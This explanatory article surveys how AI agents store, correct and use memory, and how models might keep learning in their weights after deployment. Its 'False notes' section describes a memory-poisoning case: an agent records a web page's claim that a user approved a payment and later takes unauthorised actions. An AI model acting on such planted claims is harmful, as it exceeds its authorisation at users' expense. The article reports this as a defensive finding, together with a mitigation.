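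**Stale notes** were correct when someone wrote them but no longer are. A search for a project's deadline matches the old date about as well as the new one, since the two notes use nearly the same words. An agent that only adds to its memory can therefore do worse than one with no memory, as in the study Bronsdon cites. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which removing entries that later ones contradicted kept agents accurate. Removal is harder when the contradiction is only implied. For example, if a user mentions starting work in Leeds, a saved note about their commute may now be wrong, even though they didn't mention commuting.

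A correct and current note can also be **irrelevant to the task**. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The same fact would be unhelpful if the user were choosing a restaurant for a client who can't stand spicy food. An agent might also apply its Windows fix for the git bug on a Linux machine, where the bug doesn't exist. Keeping separate memories for each project and writing notes that state when they apply both reduce this problem.

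**False notes** may be the most dangerous, because an agent has little reason to doubt them in a later session. For example, it might guess that a test failed because of the network and record that as the cause. In the next session, it would see the guess without the evidence behind it and might build on it. Summaries can also give a claim more authority than its source had. An agent might read on a web page that the user has approved a payment, and record only that the payment is approved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this problem in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Such labels would not catch the agent's wrong guess about the network, which it could correct only by checking the original log or rerunning the test.

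## Experiments on what external memory adds

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) examines how well Claude models decide what to write down and whether later checking their notes against the original log corrects the mistakes. Anthropic tested its own models, partly with software it sells. Independent benchmarks show less favourable results, though some use much weaker models.

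### Four layers and a review between sessions

Anthropic divides an agent's memory into four layers, listed in a table in 박정환's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026). Transcripts are the raw record of what the user asked and what the agent did and saw. Notes contain what the agent judged worth keeping. A wiki gathers what the agent knows about each subject into linked pages. The last layer is a short text that the harness loads into the context at the start of every session.

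In the git bug example, the transcript would contain all forty minutes of work, and a note would give the cause and the fix. A wiki page on Windows problems might link to that note, and the text loaded at the start might include one line mentioning the page.

This last layer has to stay small. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (roughly 6,000 tokens) of its main memory file, according to 机器之心. An error in this text reaches every session, and Claude follows long instruction files less reliably than short ones.

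Dreaming is a review between sessions in which a model rereads the transcripts and notes, corrects errors, merges duplicates and moves details up or down the layers. Dreaming builds on research into "sleep-time compute" by the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, in which a model uses idle time to organise information before anyone asks for it. Dreaming changes only files, while a sleep-inspired method from Google changes the model's weights. Anthropic released dreaming to selected developers in May 2026. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reports that these developers can choose how often it runs and whether to approve its changes first.

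### Learning from corrected answers

One experiment used a task from Continual Learning Bench, the benchmark on which plain in-context learning ranks first (it is unrelated to Tencent's *CL-bench*). Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it received the correct one and could write a note. Every question started a fresh session, and only the folder of notes carried over. 박정환 gives the average rewards:

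| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

The two newest models gained less from memory than Opus 5 because they did better without notes. If the maximum reward is 1, memory closed 53% of the gap between the no-notes score and a perfect score for each of them, and about 60% for Opus 5. These results give no sign that the newest generation uses memory better than the one before.

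According to 机器之心, the older models differed more in how they took notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model to complete the cycle of recording a failure, guessing the cause, testing the guess and writing down a rule. Most of its entries gave a rule and how it had confirmed the rule, along with earlier answers and warnings about mistakes.

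Sonnet 4.6 also opened its own notes before answering less than half the time, compared with nine times in ten for Sonnet 5. Adding an instruction to read the notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score.

This test favours memory in two ways. The agent was shown the right answer after every question, which seldom happens at work. The version without memory also started each question without the earlier answers, so part of the gain comes from having that feedback at all. Anthropic could isolate the effect of note-taking by comparing it with keeping all the earlier questions and answers in the context. The account in 机器之心 does not give the number of repeat runs, so a difference as small as 0.833 versus 0.838 is little evidence of a real difference.

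Anthropic also tested rules about what to record, one at a time. When told to record only failures, both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the gain from memory. This result is more informative than the comparisons between models because only the notes change. A plausible reason for the loss is that successes contain more usable information. An agent can reuse a recorded query that worked, but a note that one way of combining two tables gave the wrong total only rules out that approach.

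Anthropic therefore gives its strongest models only general guidance, which is to write a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth remembering, and leaves the rest to the models.

### What the Pokémon players wrote down

In *Pokémon Red*, Claude Fable 5 won four badges with ten files of notes, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 won one with 413. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that this comparison rests on one game per model. Because the model changed along with the notes, the contents of the two folders are more revealing than the scores.

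Sonnet 3.7 made a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met, spread over 225 folders. The notes kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine, without moving in the game. Its notes came to almost 250,000 tokens, more than its 200,000-token context window, so it could not have read them all at once. Fable 5's notes would take up about 11,000 tokens.

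Fable 5 left out of its notes anything the screen would show, such as the player's money. 机器之心 describes a main file with the current goal, plans for the next major battle and the model's own rules for using its memory. The model kept routes and tactics in two separate folders. Opus 5.5 took notes in a similar way and finished the game.

One tactic that Fable 5 saved shows how hard it is to know what to keep. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, the model added pauses between its button presses and succeeded at once. It then wrote down that it should change its timing after three failures. But catching a creature depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered, and the rule may be a harmless superstition.

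### A false note at Mt. Moon

In another part of the game, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who drops off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the mountain and can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark, but recorded it as being on the eastern side when it is on the western side.

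When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that the mountain was behind it and marked the crossing as done. It soon fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it blamed the fall on walking too far west and kept the false note. It fell three times in this run, then wrote that it should stop to avoid going in circles. After an automatic reply with an instruction to continue, it went back to the previous town. It never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the mountain.

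Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026).

Because both runs started from the same folder, the correction is a more convincing explanation here than in the comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5. But there was only one run of each kind, and Anthropic chose a folder it knew contained an important error. The experiment doesn't show how often dreaming finds errors nobody has pointed out, or how often it turns a correct note into a wrong one. Dreaming can correct a note only if the transcript contains the evidence.

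### A wiki from 350,000 files

The largest experiment used the internal documents of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored about 350,000 files and wrote a wiki about them. Each session continued from the previous one, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. They also merged duplicate pages and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then tested Claude on 25 questions about the documents and measured how many of the grading criteria its answers met.

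| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki, lowest score | 54% |
| Search and wiki, highest score | 61% |

Press accounts have quoted different rows of this table as the benefit of the wiki. Portfolio reports the rise from 13% to 48%, which compares a barely started wiki with a finished one. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* says that combining the wiki with search raised the score from 54% to 61%, but omits the score for search alone, which was 53%. A firm deciding whether to build a wiki would want to compare that 53% with the 61%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The finished wiki without search scored 48%, lower than search alone.

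A gain of eight points on 25 questions equals two more questions fully right, so a different set of questions could easily give a larger or smaller gain. The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question when Claude had both, but building it took computation too. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, which is only a guess, Claude would have to use the wiki for 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as were spent building it.

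The benefit was larger for questions that needed facts from several places. Anthropic asked Claude 24 questions about a set of merger documents. More than half of the questions required information from more than one file, and many also needed arithmetic or judgement. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. A wiki page can record in advance that a clause in one contract conflicts with a clause in another, while with search alone the model has to find both clauses and notice the conflict each time.

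### Where the wiki did not help

In another legal task, from the Harvey LAB benchmark, Claude had to write a brief, and most of the graded points could be found in a single file by searching. The wiki gave no clear advantage, because the brief had little use for the connections prepared in advance.

In another case, agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, about 1.8 times the size of the originals. The originals would come to roughly 29,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current model's context window, so Claude could have read them directly.

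A simulated company acquisition shows that how much a wiki helps depends on the instructions for building it. The brief had to describe the terms of many contracts, and several agents wrote those terms into one shared table, overwriting one another's entries and leaving terms out. A brief based on this wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Anthropic then had Claude examine the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. The new instructions required a separate page for each contract, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word.

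Coverage rose, 机器之心 reports. But Claude had revised the instructions after seeing what went wrong on this task, so the improvement may not fully carry over to another set of contracts. The first wiki failed partly because several agents were editing the same table, a common problem in shared databases that has little to do with how well a model remembers.

### Claims without a published method

Harvey, a legal AI company and Anthropic customer, used dreaming before the feature's public launch. Inventive HQ reports Harvey's claim that its task completion rate rose about sixfold in internal tests. Harvey has not published a method that would let others check this figure. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have completed no more than about 17% of the tasks beforehand. They may have been failing because of something a single note could fix, such as an unusual file format.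 In that case, the gain could be real but still be weak evidence about legal work in general.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported a 39% improvement on an internal set of search tasks after it gave the agent a memory folder and cleared old search results from its context. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the memory folder.

### Recalling a fact and using it later

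Most earlier research on memory tested recall. LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark, tests models on what speakers said in a conversation spread over up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval, from the same year, has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Some require the model to combine information from several sessions, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, or recognise that the user never mentioned something. In the standard version, the chats total about 115,000 tokens. When LongMemEval appeared, commercial assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate on it than when given only the relevant sessions.

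Both tests were hard in 2024, but their chats now fit in a million-token context window. Every question is also about the past, so the model doesn't have to work out when to use its memory. An agent at work usually gets a new task and has to recognise that something from last week is relevant.

*MemoryArena* (2026) tests this with jobs spread over several sessions, in which later parts depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might plan one person's trip and, in a later session, plan a trip for a friend who wants to share some of the same dinners. The agent has to remember what it booked and fit the new plan around it. The jobs have 4,850 parts in total. Agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo did badly on MemoryArena, and even the best memory methods had low success rates.

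This result could mean that the memory systems failed or that the tasks were too hard for the models. The mathematical tasks took senior PhDs 8 to 10 hours each to write, so a model might fail them even with perfect notes. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested a range of memory designs on two parts of the benchmark with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 270 travel tasks, every design scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. With the benchmark's own keyword search, the agent solved 15% of 40 mathematical tasks.

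Qwen3-8B scores close to zero with every memory design, probably because the model itself is the limit. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about what a model such as Opus 5.5 could do with good notes. Putting the relevant earlier results into the context at the start of each session would test whether the model is the limit.

### Outdated facts

Sonnet 3.7's trouble with outdated notes is a general problem, and several independent studies from 2026 measure it. *STALE* (2026) uses 400 situations in which something a user says later implies that an earlier memory is no longer true. It found that models can recognise that a memory is outdated and still act on it. For example, a user might tell an assistant that she takes the 7:40 train to her office, and later mention that she now works from home. The assistant may answer correctly if she asks whether she still commutes, but still put the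 train in her calendar when she asks for a plan for Tuesday.

Questions that assume the old fact, such as "What should I read on the train tomorrow?", also easily misled models. Changes that make other saved facts outdated were especially hard. If a user says she no longer goes to the office, her notes about parking and nearby lunch places also stop being useful, even though she didn't mention them when she reported the change. The study's own system, which decides what a new statement invalidates when it saves that statement, improved the results substantially.

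In *TEPA* (2026), as Bronsdon reported, an agent that only added to its memory did worse than one with no memory after the facts changed. The study also tested simple updates with 300 questions. An agent that kept every version of a fact answered 58% correctly. The study's own method, which withdraws entries that later evidence contradicts, reached 89%, as did a much simpler program that stored one value for each fact and overwrote it whenever a new value arrived. Without the withdrawal step, the study's method fell to 63%.

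Overwriting works when the software can detect that two statements are about the same fact. This is easy if both have a label such as "Ana's manager". It is harder if one note says Ana's manager is Tom and a later one says Priya will be doing Ana's annual review. *StaleBench* (2026) found that memory systems for agents do this matching with weaker methods than those database researchers developed decades ago, and lose tens of percentage points of accuracy as a result. Applying the same matching to the question as well as the stored facts closed most of the gap at no extra cost, provided the system had a list that covered the subjects of the questions.

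Sorting entries by date usually puts the newest version first if the dates are reliable, but it worked least well on the facts that changed most often, and the model's context still included old versions from further down the list. *StaleBench* compared two systems that put the same entry first for every question. When the model could not see the entries' dates, the accuracy of its answers still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another, presumably because only one of the systems gave it contradictory entries to choose between. Developers would not detect this difference by checking only whether the search finds the right entry.

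### How much to store and what to choose

Storing more information clearly helped with the Stainless documents. The model and the questions stayed the same, and the wiki's score without search rose from 13% to 48% as the agents did more work on it. The documents were too large to read in full, and their contents did not change during the test. By contrast, most of what Sonnet 3.7 recorded was either already visible on the screen or about to become false. More notes are useful if they stay true and would be hard to rediscover. Lorica similarly advises firms to have agents prioritize saving verified fixes over conversation histories.

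The best evidence that judgement matters comes from tests that kept the model fixed. Opus 5 lost most of its gain when it had to follow someone else's rule about what to record, and Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its score when it had to read and test its notes. Neither result fully separates judgement from quantity. A model that records only failures also writes fewer notes, and some of the missing notes were evidently useful.

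Some of the judgement can also come from the harness. Overwriting an old value with a new one requires no intelligence, and it matched a more elaborate system at 89%. An agent needs a capable model when a change is only implied, as with the user who stopped commuting, or when it has to decide whether a rule that worked once will work again. Newer Claude models seem to be better at this with the same kind of storage, as a folder of text files was enough for all of them. Some of the apparent progress in memory may therefore come from general progress in the models.

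Swapping the Pokémon folders would test this directly. Sonnet 3.7 would continue from Fable 5's position in the game with Fable 5's ten files, and Fable 5 would continue from Sonnet 3.7's position with Sonnet 3.7's 413 files. Each model would also continue from the same positions several times with its own style of notes. If Sonnet 3.7 won badges nearly as fast with Fable 5's files as Fable 5 had, the notes would explain most of the difference between the two. If it soon filled the folder with new files and stopped making progress, the difference would come mainly from the model.

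## Learning in the weights after deployment

Claude's weights didn't change over ten thousand steps of *Pokémon Red*, so everything it had learned about the game was in its files. A developer could instead train a model on its experience. The model then wouldn't have to find and reread a note each time, and training may suit skills that are hard to write down. But training on new material can make a model worse at things it could already do, and researchers have mostly tested the remedies on small models.

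### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a tiny model predicts what a café charges for a coffee. Its first input is 1 for every coffee, and its second is 1 if the customer brings a cup and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It first trains on customers who bring a cup and pay 2 euros. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 1. The model then correctly predicts 2 euros.

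The model next trains on customers without a cup, who pay 3 euros. The second input is now always 0, so training changes only the first weight, which rises from 1 to 3. The new prediction is correct, but the model has forgotten the first task and now predicts 4 euros for customers who bring a cup.

The model could have got both prices right with weights of 3 and −1, since a coffee costs 3 euros and bringing a cup saves 1. It forgot the first task because the new examples provided no training signal to change the second weight.

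In general, one training step on a new example b changes the prediction f for an old example a by about

$$\Delta f(a) \approx \eta\,\big(t_b - f(b)\big)\,\nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(b)$$

η is the step size, t_b is the correct answer for b, and ∇f lists how strongly the prediction depends on each weight. The dot product is large when the predictions for both examples depend on the same weights. In the café example, the dot product is 1 and the error is 2, so a step of size 1 raises the old prediction by 2 euros. A language model uses many of the same weights for almost every subject, so training on one subject can disturb its predictions on others. Mixing subjects in each batch largely prevents this during the original training.

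### Replay, penalties and added modules

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. If the café model alternates between the two groups of customers, it reaches 3 and −1. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes replay as effective but inefficient, because the amount of material to replay grows with the model's experience. Modern models also go through several rounds of training, and a developer would need to replay material from all of them.

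Another approach penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2$$

The old weights are w*, F estimates how important each one was, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Both café weights were equally important for the first task. With F and λ at 1, training moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at 1. The model then predicts 2 euros for customers who should pay 3, and 3 euros for customers who should pay 2. A stronger penalty would make the model's predictions of the old price more accurate and its predictions of the new price less accurate.

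A developer can also freeze the old weights and train a small added module. An extra weight of 2 produces both correct prices if it is switched on only for customers without a cup. Switching it on for everyone makes the old price wrong again, so something has to decide when to use the module. The most popular kind of module, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a LoRA module of rank 16 has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the original. Earlier research that Lin and colleagues cite found that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned models but also learn less.

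### Updating only a few memory slots

Another possible remedy, based on the formula for forgetting, is to store new facts by changing only weights that old abilities rarely use, which keeps the dot product small. Lin and colleagues tried this with a model of 1.3 billion weights that had a table of a million memory slots in place of one feedforward layer. Each slot has a key and a value, and the model looks up slots much as attention looks up earlier tokens. The entries are weights set by training, so they last beyond the session.

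Training every slot that a new passage uses still caused forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The team therefore scored each slot i by how specific it was to the new material:

$$\text{score}(i) = (\text{share of lookups in the new batch}) \times \log\frac{1000+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here n_i is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, in which the model used slot i. A slot used in all 1,000 batches scores zero, however often the new material uses it. The team then trained only the highest-scoring slots. When the material was single facts, they trained 500 slots at a time, or about half a million parameters.

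In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each rephrased many times to fill a training batch. Its score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. A second test used 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles. The model learned as much from these with full fine-tuning and LoRA as with the sparse method, but it forgot more.

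These are large differences, and Lin and colleagues used the best settings they found for each method. It is less clear how long the advantage would last. Learning a thousand facts at 500 slots each takes 500,000 slot updates, equal to half the number of slots in the table, so a model that learned thousands more would have to overwrite slots containing earlier new facts. The tests also measured only recall of facts, not whether the model could learn a skill this way.

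The original method needs a model built with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models. It found that the models again learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning taught them little and made them much worse at school mathematics problems.

### Models that write their own training data

Besides protecting old knowledge, a model has to absorb new knowledge, and fine-tuning on a plain text is a poor way to learn from it. In SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, the model generates synthetic training data from an input and then works out how best to learn from it, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*. For a passage about a treaty, the data might include the treaty's consequences and several restatements of its terms.

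SEAL uses reinforcement learning to improve this writing. The model writes several versions of the training material, and the software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy then does better on a test, the software rewards the model for the version that trained it. Testing each version requires a round of fine-tuning, which limits how many the method can try.

Google researchers later ran SEAL to compare it with their own method. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 31.9% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them. Fine-tuning on one passage at a time raised this to 33.4%, and SEAL raised it to 46.7%. This agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found when they added written-out inferences to the training data. However, SEAL does not prevent forgetting, which can build up as the model trains on one passage after another. It also needs test questions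 to score each attempt, and these are rarely available in ordinary work.

### Weights that change as the model reads

Test-time training updates weights while the model processes its input, usually to compress a long context. In one common version, a small network M learns to return each token's value v when given its key k. After each token, the software takes a gradient step to reduce the error ½‖M(k) − v‖². If M is a single matrix S, the step is

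$$S \leftarrow S - \eta\,k^{\top}(kS - v)$$

DeltaNet makes this correction to its fixed-size state, so there is no sharp line between a state that stores the context and weights that learn from it. Titans, a Google design, replaces the matrix with a small multilayer network. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Titans as a way to handle very long contexts quickly by updating the model's core memory while it runs.

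In many versions, the software resets these weights before the next input, so the information is lost. Saving the weights would preserve it but bring back the risk of forgetting earlier knowledge.

Nested Learning, also from Google, adds update speeds between the extremes of attention and frozen feedforward layers. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In the Hope architecture, feedforward blocks are chained together and update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 5,000 and the last every 10,000. Each block adds up the gradients since its last update and applies them together, so the slower blocks respond to patterns that persist over longer stretches of text.

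Slow blocks delay forgetting but don't prevent it. In this example, all three blocks update at once every 10,000 tokens, and each update still stores new knowledge in the same weights as the old.

### Google's sleep method

*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, builds on Hope by adding periods in which the model stops taking input. The team released the first version of the paper in September 2025, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026.

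The first stage, consolidation, moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one before new training overwrites it. Suppose a fast block has learned a firm's new expenses policy and is about to be trained on other material. The software computes the block's new weights but does not use them yet. It then adds a small low-rank module, called an expert, to the next slower block.

At this point there are two versions of the model. The teacher still has the old fast block, which contains the policy. The student has the updated fast block and the new expert. The software trains only the new expert until the student's output resembles the teacher's. Because the older weights stay frozen, this training can't overwrite them. The student then becomes the working model, and the software clears the temporary experts that earlier sleeps added to the fast block.

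During consolidation, the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student also continues passages the teacher began, and earns a reward for matching the teacher's meaning and wording. This process doesn't require the original documents, but a detail that never appears in the generated text may not reach the new expert.

The second stage is called dreaming, the same name Anthropic uses for its review of note files, but this stage trains the weights. It builds on SEAL. The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, with some randomly chosen experts switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. The software uses gradients to select the examples likely to be most useful and adds a few random ones. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each example and rewards those that improved test performance.

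### What the sleep results show

In the comparison with SEAL, models answered questions about passages they could no longer see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time and after training on 200 together.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
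| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The full method beat SEAL by 2.2 points in one comparison and 3.0 in another. The second comparison used 974 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the lead could partly be chance. Removing dreaming lowered the score by 13.2 points with one passage and 10 with 200, so most of the benefit came from practice material the model wrote for itself, which SEAL already used. The table doesn't include a model with the passage in its context, which would probably score far higher.

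The paper reports a larger lead on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Its sleep method solved 80% and SEAL solved 72.5%. But the test used only eight puzzles, selected after removing those unsolvable under standard conditions. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each puzzle, which would mean 32 successes out of 40 for the sleep method and 29 for SEAL. A difference of three successes would be very little evidence that one method is better.

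The ten-million-token result comes from BABILong, which scatters simple facts through long stretches of unrelated text and asks questions that combine them. The sleep model's score stayed nearly perfect at ten million tokens, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000. But the sleep model had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's training material, and the GPT models had not. Without that fine-tuning, all the small models in the comparison, including the sleep model, did much worse.

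The comparison with Titans is fairer, because Titans had the same kind of fine-tuning. The two performed about equally up to a million tokens, after which Titans' performance fell sharply. The sleep model evidently learned which facts this test would ask about and kept them for a very long time. That is useful when a developer knows in advance what will matter, but a fixed amount of memory can't guarantee that the model could answer questions about any detail in ten million tokens of arbitrary documents.

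A translation test measured forgetting more directly. Models learned from material in Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. When they learned both in sequence, performance with ordinary in-context learning fell nearly to its starting level. The sleep model with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged performance on at least one language.

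Consolidation also helped an 8-billion-weight Qwen model with competition mathematics. Its score rose from 73.8 to 79.2 on one year's competition but only from 68.1 to 69.0 on the next year's. Without the added experts, the model still reached 78.2 on the first competition, so most of that gain came from the training method rather than the extra capacity.

Consolidation avoids some forgetting by using more weights, and the slowest block has no slower block to move its contents into. A model that sleeps every night for years would have to keep growing or eventually reuse old experts. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, notes that Google's post doesn't specify how much computing a sleep requires and that no outside team has replicated the results.

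### A different paper about sleep

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method from Google's. The two are easy to confuse, especially since ICML lists this paper as *Language Models Need Sleep*. Its model combines attention with state-space layers. Before the software clears the KV cache, the model goes over the recent context several times and stores it in the state-space layers' fast weights, using an update rule learned in training. The method adds no experts and does not train the model on data it generates.

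The model does extra computation during sleep so that it can answer quickly afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this on artificial patterns, finding connections in graphs, and mathematics problems. More passes over the context helped, most of all on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. These results concern how well a model processes what it has just read, and provide little evidence about whether it could keep learning for months.

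### When notes are enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compared methods that change the prompt with methods that change the weights. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning. One prompt method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Another, ACE, maintains a playbook of advice. The training methods included self-distillation, in which the previous version of the model acts as a teacher to keep the new version's answers close to its own.

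| What changes | Notes or rewritten prompts | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | Quick gains, mostly lost at the next task | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting score on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia | Largest gains on changed facts, with losses on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning made smaller gains without those losses |
| Weak patterns in company filings | No gain on later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years |
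| Steps that depend on earlier actions in an email program | Success on three-step jobs rose from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success on three-step jobs rose from 0% to 40% |

The first row is weaker evidence against notes than it seems. GEPA improved by almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the same prompt for biology. A harness could avoid the loss by saving the financial prompt in a file and loading it for financial questions. The experiment is a good reason to store several prompts, since it shows that a single prompt makes a poor long-term memory.

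The test of changed facts used monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. GEPA scored 0.24 out of 1 on changed facts, the highest of the eight methods but still low. Self-distillation, which had done well on the three tasks, did badly here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A method that keeps a model close to its old answers has trouble replacing one that is no longer true. None of the methods retrieved current articles, which would be the obvious way to handle changing facts. Overwriting stored values worked well in the tests of outdated memories described earlier.

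Company filings are harder to handle with notes. The model had to predict from an annual report whether the company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each filing contains only weak evidence, so a model has to combine evidence from hundreds of them. The prompt methods produced general advice about reading financial reports, which did not help with later years. Reinforcement learning also did badly, because it rewards correct predictions even when they are just luck, as they often are.

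Even the 62% for self-distillation is uncertain. The filings ran only to 2020, so the last averages for "later years" covered only a year or two. If most shares rose in that time, a model could score well on those averages by always predicting a rise.

One job in the email test was to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular message. The test shows that both the playbook and training can help an agent at work. It doesn't show which is better, because the playbook was tested on a model with 32 billion weights and training on one with 8 billion. The smaller model also learned by imitating a stronger agent, which is easier than learning from its own mistakes.

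The tests suggest that notes can handle procedures and explicit facts when the harness loads the right ones. Training has a clearer advantage when the useful knowledge is a faint pattern across many cases, as when a clinician learns to notice that a patient looks unwell. Harrington and colleagues go further and conclude that prompt methods alone are insufficient in most settings. That may be true of a model with 8 billion weights, but in Anthropic's experiments newer and stronger models took much better notes, so a stronger model might narrow the gap between notes and training.

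### The cost of separate weights

If a model learned each user's habits in its weights, the developer would have to store and run a different set of weights for each user. At present, many users share one set. To produce a token, the processor reads all the weights from memory, and one read can serve a batch of users.

The weights of Llama 3.1 70B occupy 140 GB. When the model serves 50 users in a batch, one read of the weights produces a token for each user, which works out to 2.8 GB per token. If every user had a full personal copy, the copies would occupy 7 TB and each token would require reading 140 GB, about 50 times as much. That would be far too expensive for an ordinary subscription.

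A small module for each user requires storing and reading much less data than a full personal copy of the weights. A rank-16 LoRA module on every weight matrix of this model has about 207 million numbers and takes up 414 MB, as much as the KV cache for about 1,260 tokens. The processor can run the shared weights for the whole batch and add each user's module separately, which raises the data read per token from 2.8 GB to about 3.2 GB. Modules for a million users would need 414 terabytes of storage, which a large company could afford. Serving costs therefore rule out full personal copies but not small modules, though these may be too small to hold years of experience.

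Changing the weights also makes prompt caching less useful. The stored keys and values depend on the weights that produced them, so updating those weights makes old caches inaccurate. Users with different modules may be unable to share a cache for the same opening instructions.

The training itself takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, because the software must also work out how to change each weight. If the method rephrases each fact 64 times, as a full batch did in the trivia test, learning a text takes nearly 200 times as much computation as reading it once. Saving a note takes almost no computation by comparison.

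### Feedback, deletion and testing

Most methods that reward good answers require a way to tell which answers were good. In research, a program can often check this. After deployment, a user may get a bad answer and close the window without comment, and a thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant. In the filings test, reinforcement learning with an unreliable reward made predictions worse.

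Unlike a fact in a note file, a fact learned in the weights is mixed with the effects of other training. Removing one fact without damaging the rest is an open research problem, according to Search Engine Journal. Modules make this easier only if each one has a clear owner. Deleting a user's personal module removes everything learned in it, but deleting one of Google's expert modules would also remove whatever else the model stored during that sleep. Restoring old values in a sparse memory could also damage later facts that use the same slots.

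A developer normally tests a model before release and then serves that version unchanged. If the weights changed every night, a week of safety tests would end with results for a version several updates old. New training could weaken the model's refusals or its ability to follow instructions, just as it can weaken knowledge. A developer could run a short set of tests after every update and restore the previous version if one failed, but this would be much harder for a million personal models than for one shared model. Sharing updates across all copies would avoid personal versions and let every copy benefit from what one learns, but it would also make it more important to keep private information out of the updates.

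### What developers have released

The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic describe to users store and retrieve text. Developers also train later models on some user conversations, which is a slow form of learning from use. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has released a model whose weights keep updating from use between versions.

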